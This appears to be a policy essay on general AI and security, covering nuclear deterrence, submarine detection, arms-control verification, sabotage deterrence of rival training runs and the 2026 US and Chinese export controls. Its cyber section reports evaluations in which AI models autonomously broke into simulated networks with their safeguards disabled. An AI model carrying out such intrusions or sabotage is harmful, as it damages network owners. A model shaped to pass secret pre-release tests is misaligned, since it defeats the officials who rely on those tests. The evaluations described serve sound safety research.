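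Governments have long worried about losing the ability to give orders. According to Lalwani, American nuclear command relies on more than 150 systems, and some countries' bunkers are 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the captain opens if he or she concludes that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead. An attack on command systems might therefore only delay retaliation, though a delay could give the attacker time to hunt for launchers.

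Strategists also disagree about how complete a first strike has to be. Most academics think losing even a few cities would make victory meaningless. American policy has long aimed to limit the damage by threatening the other side's weapons, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. If that view is right, AI could make an American threat more believable well before it made a perfect strike possible.

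### Finding submarines

Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly find submarines by listening. Modern missile submarines are so quiet that a British one and a French one collided in the Atlantic in 2009. An AI could combine faint signals from thousands of sensors, including sonar and magnetic detectors, and pick out patterns that people would miss.

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation proposes three further tools for tracking submarines. Radar satellites could look for the slight surface wake of a moving submarine, which researchers have detected in some conditions. Laser satellites could find even stationary submarines down to about 200 metres, but only in clear weather. Underwater drones could then follow each submarine.

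The drones matter most because a sighting soon goes out of date. A submarine moving at 10 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres one hour after a satellite detects it. After twelve hours the circle covers about 45,000 square kilometres, larger than Switzerland. Winter-Levy notes that most underwater drones run out of power quickly and cannot communicate secretly over long distances. Some would also have to patrol near the rival's coast, where its navy could destroy them.

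Submarines can become vulnerable for a time, as Soviet ones did during the Cold War. From the 1960s to the 1980s the United States Navy was good at tracking them, as they were noisy and had to pass through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. The Soviet Union was slow to respond. Even so, the United States was never able to destroy every Soviet weapon at once.

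Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. That forecast depends on the pace of research. If AI made sensor research 3.6 times faster, as in the earlier example where thinking takes 80 percent of the time, 20 years of that research would take less than six years. Countermeasures might also improve faster, but only for a country with good AI of its own.

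Fearon relays a suggestion that submarines could hide in lakes such as Superior, Baikal and Qinghai, where no enemy could follow. This would work better for the United States and Russia than for China, since Lake Qinghai is only about 30 metres deep.

### Whether AI could make a first strike affordable

Pimpale argues that cost, more than physics, has protected nuclear arsenals. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the side building missiles wins the contest. He expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s for the country that leads in AI, while its rival's costs stay the same. The leader could then afford large fleets of satellites and interceptors.

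His example requires a larger saving than he forecasts. In the example, the price of an interceptor falls a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000. A tenfold reduction would bring it to $1 million, the same as the missile, and the defender could still add decoys that cost much less.

Pimpale's figures for two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, also make a tenfold saving look difficult. Research and administration account for roughly half to two-thirds of their spending. If AI did all of that work for nothing, the companies' costs would fall to between 31 and 51 percent of what they are now, a two- to threefold saving. Pimpale expects components to become cheaper too. A star tracker, which measures a satellite's orientation, can cost more than $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. But some of the difference pays for testing, which AI may not shorten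 as much as design.

A leading country whose economy had outgrown its rival's could afford interceptors even if they cost more than the missiles they stopped. No country is close to that position now. Winter-Levy puts the cost of one proposed American missile shield at about $3.5 trillion over 20 years, and says it might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

Pimpale adds that accurate missiles with smaller warheads could reduce the death toll of a first strike from millions to tens of thousands, which he thinks might weaken the taboo against using nuclear weapons. A president would still have to launch hundreds of these missiles based on an untested plan.

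Large projects would also give the rival years of warning, because it could see the satellites being launched. An AI that better analyzed the intelligence the United States already collects would be harder to notice. Winter-Levy therefore thinks the main danger would come during a period when AI improves faster than the threatened state adapts.

### AI attacks on computer networks

Of the parts of a disarming strike, AI has recently made the clearest progress on breaking into networks. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network the institute has built. The network had strong security controls, and its designers had not deliberately left a way in. Both OpenAI models broke in without human help in every run they completed, whereas the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A model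 first beat the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended company only in April.

In Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup mistake gave the models extra access at the start.

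How much these conditions matter depends on the attacker. A criminal using the public version would face the safeguards, but a government could obtain a version without them. The missing security team matters more in war. The AI Security Institute had noted earlier in the year that its simulations did not penalise a model for setting off alarms. An intruder in a nuclear command network would have to avoid every alarm for hours, because a rival that noticed might launch. Parts of such a network may also have no outside connection.

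Twelve successes in 12 attempts are also weaker evidence than they look. A model that succeeded only 78 percent of the time would have about a 5 percent chance of succeeding 12 times in a row (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). Ruling out a success rate below 99 percent to the same standard would take about 300 successes in a row, and the result would apply only to that network. These figures illustrate Fearon's point about testing. A military can test a model on a copy of the enemy's network, but the accuracy of the copy depends on what the military's spies know about the real one.

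The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39 percent of the "hard" challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved none of the "elite" challenges. It did slightly worse on the "medium" challenges than on the hard ones, so the difficulty labels are a rough guide at best.

These results show that the ability to attack ordinary networks can change greatly from one model to the next, but they don't show that AI can disable a nuclear arsenal. Military supply and transport systems may resemble company networks more than nuclear command does. The weaknesses in current encryption that AI found in the same week may give attackers another way in. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded to the Zero Energy results with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands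 a response* (2026).

Defenders will use AI too, but an NCSC official thinks attackers currently gain more because they can use it more freely, as Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. Attackers lose little if an agent crashes the target's computers, while defenders who let an agent change a working network may cut off their own users.

### The limits of speed and genius

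A country might try to win a conventional war with better AI, without attacking its rival's nuclear weapons. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, doubts that intelligence would be as decisive in war as it is in chess, because a good enemy avoids being predictable. In rock-paper-scissors, an extreme case, a superintelligence and a child would each win one game in three on average against an opponent who chooses at random.

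Real war leaves more room for skill, but the best plan may still be a gamble. Germany defeated France in 1940 by sending its main force through the Ardennes forest. If the French and British had realised this sooner, they might have cut off the German army. In Weisiger's view, an AI might have identified the best gamble but could not have made it safe.

The advantage of speed is also limited. Machines that react faster than people could overwhelm a local defence with drones, but the enemy would shoot many of them down and learn to jam the rest. Both sides in Ukraine have countered drones with jammers and simple nets. The pace of an AI-led offensive would then depend on how fast factories could replace the lost drones. Fearon expects AI to favour defenders on land because attackers have to cross open ground, where improving sensors are increasingly likely to detect them.

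These arguments apply best to wars between advanced militaries. The gap between an army with very good AI and one with none could be as large as the gap between the two sides in the Gulf War, and most countries have no nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Even nuclear powers would be vulnerable abroad. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that the United States could hardly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. They think a country that lost the race to AGI could lose its power to police the world but still defend its own territory.

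The military advantage from general intelligence would be very large, but it would not let one country impose its will on all others. Fearon argues that when nuclear powers confront each other, the outcome depends less on strength than on which side is willing to take the greater risk. A weaker state defending its own territory will often take more risk than its opponent.

### Attacks based on belief

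Fear that a rival will gain a decisive advantage can cause a war even if the fear is mistaken. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, makes this point about preventive attack in another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. In a preventive attack, a state uses force now because it expects to be in a worse position later. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 partly because its leaders thought their position would weaken over time.

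A simple formula, which is not Mueller's own, shows why belief matters. An attack will look worthwhile to a government if:

**p × q × L > C**

Here *p* is the government's estimate of the probability that its rival's AI will lead to domination. *L* is how bad that would be, *q* is the chance that an attack would prevent it, and *C* is how bad the government expects the consequences of attacking to be. If *L* is 100, *C* is 10 and *q* is one half, the government will want to attack once *p* is above 20 percent, whatever the true probability is.

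Mueller sorts the ways of preventing such an attack into three groups, which roughly match the other terms. Protecting data centres and keeping spare capacity elsewhere lowers *q*. Threatening retaliation raises *C*, though the threat is weak if the attacker expects to remain anonymous, as it might after a cyberattack or covert sabotage. Reassurance, such as sharing technology, lowers *p* or *L*. These methods can conflict, because a country that hides its laboratories to protect them will look more threatening.

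Mueller also advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its military. AI companies have the opposite incentive, since grand predictions attract investors. He adds that China might not want to attack. It could let American companies do the expensive work and then copy the results. Moonshot is about three months behind the frontier, which makes that a reasonable plan.

In the same collection, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether a faster race to AGI would help. Kreps thinks a long period of uncertainty before AGI is the most dangerous, because governments will misjudge each other, so faster and more open progress might be safer. Brundage replies that haste already leads companies to neglect safety. Both could be right, since a shorter race might reduce suspicion between governments but make accidents more likely.

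Fear could also make nuclear forces less safe, even without starting a war. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that beliefs about technological progress affect how much risk countries will accept when adding AI to their nuclear systems. A government that expected an attack on its leaders might give junior officers authority to launch, or build a new version of Dead Hand. Either step would help preserve its ability to retaliate, but would also make an accidental launch more likely.

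### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, propose that states keep the peace by deterring one another from rushing to superintelligence. Each would threaten to sabotage any rival's attempt, starting with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs and possibly going on to attack power stations or data centres. Knowing this, each government would hold back. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

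"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that something like mutual deterrence already exists, in which a state that seeks dominance through AI can expect rivals to sabotage its projects, because data centres are large, fragile and hard to hide. To keep this deterrence stable, the paper recommends that governments make clear which acts would bring which responses, and build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

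The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak on timing. A nuclear power retaliates after an obvious attack, but a saboteur has to act before the rival succeeds. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, objected in 2025 that states may be unable to observe each other's progress well enough to do this. Satellites can photograph a data centre, but they cannot show whether the researchers inside have found a better training method. A government might therefore attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Pimpale adds that sabotage would be too late once the leader had trained capable enough models.

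Another criticism is that the punishment might not deter a state that is losing the race. Mueller and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Michael Mazarr, have pointed out that such a state might welcome an exchange of sabotage, as a chess player would gladly give up a rook to take a queen. Mutual destruction deters because both sides would lose nearly everything, but if they lose only data centres, the side with fewer of them loses less and narrows the gap.

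Sabotage may also do too little damage. A delay like OpenAI's two-week pause in July 2026 would not cancel even a three-month lead, so a saboteur would have to strike repeatedly or use missiles, which would carry a much greater risk of war. But models that can break into well-protected networks should make covert sabotage easier. MAIM therefore seems more likely to describe how rivals will behave than to keep them at peace.

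### Destructive means for small groups

Fearon worries less about conquest by a superpower than about what he calls the "democratization" of weapons of mass destruction. If AGI let anyone design and release a deadly infectious disease, he writes, more than one of the world's eight billion people would try. The threat of nuclear retaliation would not deter such people.

Cyberattacks give an early indication of how such abilities spread. In September 2026 software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates, but attacks had not risen to match. Two months later the NCSC reported a marked increase in attacks that used AI (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). The attackers relied largely on cheap open models and free hacking tools. None of the weaknesses they exploited were new, so AI had made familiar attacks faster and cheaper without giving the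 attackers new abilities.

If open-weight models stay six or seven months behind the leading closed models in cybersecurity, anyone could have the cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra by about the middle of 2027. However, the AI Security Institute has warned that past lags do not show whether open models will match the latest jumps in ability. A dangerous disease is harder to produce than a computer attack because it requires laboratory work.

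Fearon also expects AI to help individuals and small groups spread propaganda. He doubts that it could make most people believe whatever its owner wanted. He thinks it would more likely make people trust each other less and find it harder to act together. He concedes that social media has already had this effect without much help from AI, so any further harm would be hard to measure.

The great powers share an interest in keeping the most destructive capabilities away from such groups, just as the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Nuclear weapons were easier to control because uranium enrichment plants are hard to hide and have few other uses, while a laboratory that could make a dangerous virus may also be developing a vaccine.

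## What separate treatment of general AI would require of governments

The great powers could agree that some uses of AI are too dangerous and still be unable to check whether anyone was keeping the agreement. How much this matters depends on the kind of special treatment proposed. People who call general AI a distinctive security concern may mean that it deserves more money and attention than other technologies, that it needs its own institutions, or that governments should restrict who can build, export or use it.

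A technology can merit one kind of separate treatment without the others. The American wartime research agency spent more on radar than on anything else, but the government closed the agency in 1947. Nearly every country has a separate regulator for civil aviation because investigating crashes takes specialists, a reason that doesn't depend on aircraft mattering more than electricity.

To justify giving a technology higher priority, governments need evidence that a lead in it would bring a great deal of power or that an accident would do a great deal of harm. To justify a new institution, they need evidence that existing ones lack the skills or that no single one covers the problem. General AI meets the second requirement fairly easily. One model may help a chemist, a hacker and a supply officer, so without a shared institution, the agencies responsible for weapons, networks and trade would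 each have to learn to test the same model. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, already do some of this testing.

Restrictions are the hardest to justify because they take benefits away from ordinary users and work only if officials can find out who is breaking them.

### Why AI is hard to inspect

States that agree to limit a weapon need enough information to detect cheating, but each wants to keep its other secrets. Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception*, a 2023 study of 24 military technologies, explains how two features of a technology affect this trade-off.

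*Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It is high when the two versions look different, come from different production lines, are kept in different places and take a long time to convert. *Integration* is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. An inspector who enters a shipyard to count battleships can also see everything else being built there. Inspecting a widely used technology therefore gives more away, so the breadth that makes it valuable also makes it harder to inspect. Vaynman and Volpe adapted the idea of integration from the economics of general-purpose technologies.

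Long-range rockets show how much it matters whether military and civilian versions of a technology can be told apart. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles, but Soviet space rockets used the same boosters and launch pads as Soviet missiles. The Americans asked to inspect both, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the missiles were in buried silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and still stood on open pads. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

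By contrast, a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and from the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union used satellites for more and more purposes. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a complete ban, and that inspections might expose sensitive American secrets.

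| Technology | Military use easy to recognise? | Widely used? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, since 1945 | No | No | Treaty with intrusive inspections |
| Long-range rockets, 1944–1970 | No | No | Proposals failed |
| Long-range rockets, since 1970 | Yes | No | Limits, checked in several ways |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | Yes | Yes | Limits, with few or restricted inspections |
| Spacecraft, since 1970 | No | Yes | No new limits |
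| Biological, since 1953 | No | Only in civilian life | Ban without verification |
| AI (a forecast) | No | Yes | Controls expected to fail |

Aerospace spans more than one category in this scheme, since a bomber is easy to recognise but a hostile satellite is not. AI falls in what Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone", where military use is hard to recognise and the technology is widespread. An army may plan its deliveries with the same model that a supermarket uses. To tell military from civilian use, an inspector would need access to the software and data, and might learn how the army fights or how the developer makes its models, whereas inspecting a nuclear power station reveals hardly anything about the country's tanks.

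This account of AI is convincing, but the historical data do not test it. Vaynman and Volpe left out technologies that only improve other weapons, such as electricity, to which they later compared AI. Their scores also leave a lot unexplained. Chemical and biological technology score the same for the recent period (hard to recognise, little used by armed forces, and common in industry), yet states accepted thorough inspections for chemical weapons and none for biological ones. The chemical industry had pressed for limits on inspectors' access to protect its trade secrets, so careful negotiation can sometimes overcome a bad score.

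### What existing controls can observe

| Control | Main rule | What others can observe | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | No diversion of civilian material to bombs | Inspectors measure material and use seals, cameras and samples | Secret sites |
| Missile Technology Control Regime, 1987 | Members restrict exports of large missiles and their parts | Licence applications, shipments and test flights | No inspectors, and some sellers are not members |
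| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | No development or stockpiling of biological weapons | Mainly what governments choose to declare | No routine inspections |

Nuclear safeguards work as well as they do because inspectors can weigh nuclear material. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, so it knows how much missing material should cause alarm. Even so, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors were visiting its declared sites.

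The closest equivalent in AI to the plutonium in a bomb is the amount of computing used to train a model. Physics fixes how much plutonium a bomb needs, but better methods and data keep reducing the computing needed for any given ability. A limit set to cover only the most capable models this year would therefore miss equally capable ones later. It also would not distinguish between models by purpose.

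The missile regime is a voluntary arrangement whose members apply the strictest rules to systems that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. Rocket motors have to be physically shipped across borders, and radar and satellites can detect test flights. But anyone who has a model's parameters can send them abroad over the internet.

The Biological Weapons Convention is the closest parallel to the problem with AI. The Soviet Union signed it but secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection plan because it expected inspections to miss violations and expose commercial secrets. These are the two difficulties that Vaynman and Volpe describe.

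In *The Path of Most Resistance*, Dumbacher (2025) expects governments to control AGI as loosely as they have controlled other information technologies. States coordinate their use of radio frequencies and have discussed norms for cyberattacks at the United Nations, but they have no agreement on automation. By contrast, treaties cover aviation, spaceflight and nuclear fission. Dumbacher thinks this is partly because the harms of information technologies are intangible and hard to pin down, so leaders have less reason to hurry. This is a plausible prediction of what governments will do but a weaker guide to the danger, because AI agents that break into networks do damage without being built into any weapon.

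### A cartel of states and companies

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe suggest a way out of the dead zone. Since AI doesn't naturally come in distinct military and civilian versions, the leading states and companies could create the difference by forming a cartel. Its members would mark their military systems with a cryptographic watermark, run them on special chips or separate networks, and design them so that people could follow their reasoning. Anyone buying military AI from a member would have to accept the same rules.

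The model for a general AI agreement is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports and restrict what outsiders can buy. Companies might join such an agreement to win government contracts or to avoid being shut out of markets. American chemical companies supported the chemical weapons treaty partly because exclusion could have cost them $600 million a year in sales.

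A watermark identifies a system as military, but a system without one may still be military. A nuclear inspector who finds highly enriched uranium at a secret site has strong evidence of cheating. Finding an unmarked language model is little evidence of cheating, because millions of offices have one.

Armed forces are also moving in the opposite direction by adopting commercial models such as Claude. If Ding and Dafoe's industrial dependency hypothesis is right, a separate military version would probably be worse and more expensive.

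Vaynman and Volpe doubt that one dominant state could impose rules because they think AI lacks choke points, but they underrate the chip supply chain. In a footnote, they more cautiously say the cartel would work only if a secret lead would not last long or bring a large advantage, and if the first state to build AGI could not eliminate its rivals. The cartel could therefore work if general AI turns out to be much like electricity, but its members would have strong reason to cheat if Aschenbrenner is right about decisive superiority.

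### How governments rank technologies

The Trump administration released its *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026) on 18 August. According to Willrich (2026), no administration had published a document with that title since 1995. The strategy updates the official list of critical and emerging technologies. Tom's Hardware's *White House cuts data centers, batteries, and AR* reports that agencies use the list when they write export rules, screen foreign investment and set research budgets.

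The White House names 14 areas, down from 18 in 2024, and lists them alphabetically without ranking them. AI shares one area with autonomous systems, and foundation models, the large models that people adapt to many tasks, are one of that area's 12 subfields. The list no longer includes advanced gas turbine engines, such as jet engines, although the administration still wants clear superiority in the air. The omission is odd if the list is meant to show what rivals cannot copy, but less so for a list of emerging technologies.

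The rest of the strategy comes closer to a ranking. For the battlefield, the White House gives priority to undersea warfare, space, and AI and autonomy, supported by 12 of the 14 areas. The other two, biotechnology and quantum technology, appear with AI in a separate group of technologies that might transform security at some unknown date. Breaking Defense's *New White House strategy clarifies military tech priorities* (2026) describes this group as possible game-changers.

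AI is thus the only technology in both groups. The White House justifies including it in the second by saying that reaching or even approaching AGI could bring "fundamentally new opportunities and threats". American policy therefore treats AGI as more than ordinary AI, but groups it with engineered diseases and quantum sensors, which are also uncertain but are not general-purpose technologies.

Other American lists are shorter. The 2025 National Security Strategy singles out AI, biotechnology and quantum computing as fields in which American technology and standards should lead the world. In November 2025 the Pentagon cut its priorities from 14 to six: applied AI, biomanufacturing, logistics under attack, quantum and battlefield information, directed energy, and hypersonic weapons. A shorter list is more useful to an official dividing a budget, but these six mix a technology with hundreds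 of uses, a class of missile and a military task, and the Pentagon gave no common measure for comparing them.

China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 sets a different kind of goal for AI than for other technologies. In its recommendations for the plan, the Communist Party called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips, machine tools, scientific instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing, most of which China struggles to make or has to import. For AI, the party also wanted use throughout the economy, under a programme called AI Plus. The government had already set a target of more than 90 percent adoption for intelligent devices and agents by 2030. A target for use suits a general-purpose technology better than a target for invention, although officials may find ways to meet it only on paper.

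In 2025, Harvard's Belfer Center published the Critical and Emerging Technologies Index, one of the few rankings with explicit weights. It scores 25 countries and gives semiconductors 35 percent of the total, AI 25, biotechnology 20, space 15 and quantum 5. One criterion for the weights, "systemic leverage", is close to generality. A ten-point gain in AI would raise a country's overall score by 2.5 points, compared with 3.5 for the same gain in semiconductors.

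However, adding up separate scores leaves out spillovers between technologies. If better AI improves a country's drug research, the benefit appears in the index only later, as a higher biotechnology score. None of these rankings measures how much a lead in one technology would help in the others, though such spillovers are the main reason to think general AI might be special.

### The 2026 measures on AI models

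In June 2026 a presidential order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the US government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) concludes that the result is licensing in practice.

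The government thus has a special control on general models but no clear rules for using it. Export law lets officials act quickly, but it was designed to keep technology from foreign rivals, not to judge whether a model is safe to release at home. The Information reported in November, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, that officials would not disclose how the framework works. Some secrecy about the tests makes sense, since a company could train a model to pass them. It is harder to defend secrecy about who decides, on what grounds, and how a company can appeal.

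China published its own proposal on 16 October. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would ban exports of 14 more technologies and restrict 26 others. AI accounts for 23 of the 40, solar power for 12 and biomedicine for five. The ban would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and of agents used in defence or core government work. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that Beijing calls the revision routine and says it is not aimed at any country.

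AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft rules cover running restricted models on computers abroad, but not foreigners' use of them through a programming interface. A Chinese company could therefore keep a restricted model in China and still sell foreigners access to it. Technology already made public through open-source releases is exempt, so the rules could not take back open-weight models that foreigners have already downloaded.

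Models with at least 2 trillion parameters might also face restrictions, according to China Money Network's *China’s Proposal to Restrict Export of AI, Chip, and Solar Technologies* (2026), though stronger sources have not confirmed that figure. Parameter count would be easy to check but a poor guide to danger, since a newer, smaller model can outperform an older, larger one.

If Beijing used licences to discourage future open-weight releases, countries that rely on Chinese models would lose one of their cheapest ways of keeping up. American policy on such models is also unsettled. Stan (2026) points out in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that the August strategy never mentions them and that the White House still had to produce a separate plan for AI.

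### The costs of restriction and of ordinary treatment

Restricting a widely useful technology can do harm, as it did with encryption. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon, so American companies sold foreigners a version with 40-bit keys, which have about 1.1 trillion possible values (2⁴⁰). In 1995 a French researcher took eight days to find one using spare time on about 120 computers. Foreign companies had good reason to write their own stronger programs, and the US government had lifted most of the limits by 2000. In 2015 researchers discovered that many websites still accepted the weak keys, which allowed attackers to spy on Americans too.

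Restrictions on general AI could do more damage than that, because it has so many uses. If military power depends on a large civilian industry, rules that slow civilian use would also weaken the armed forces they were meant to protect. Foreign customers who feared another sudden withdrawal like the one in June might choose Chinese models.

Treating AI as an ordinary product carries a different risk, because governments usually regulate products after accidents reveal what is wrong with them. This worked fairly well for electricity, since a badly wired house endangers the people in or near it, and inspectors can apply what they learn to the next house. A model that is very good at breaking into networks could harm thousands of organisations before anyone wrote a rule. If the model ran only on a company's own computers, the company could switch it off, but nobody could recall copies that the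 public had downloaded.

Suppose a pre-release test causes a month's delay that costs users $1 billion, and has a 1 percent chance of preventing a disaster. The delay is worth it if the disaster would cost more than $100 billion. People who expect AI to resemble electricity will estimate both the chance and the damage to be much lower than people who expect it to act on its own, so the two groups can disagree about requiring the test even if they both accept this calculation.

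A delay may do less harm than it first appears, because users can keep working with the previous model and miss only the new one's improvements. A permanent restriction, or one that covered every model, would do far more harm.

The useful length of a delay depends on how soon others catch up. The best open-weight model is about three months behind, so a 30-day delay would use up about a third of a company's public lead. Holding a model back for much longer than three months would do little to keep its general abilities from rivals, though the lead is longer in cybersecurity. A delay would be most useful if software makers had the model during that time and repaired the flaws it found.
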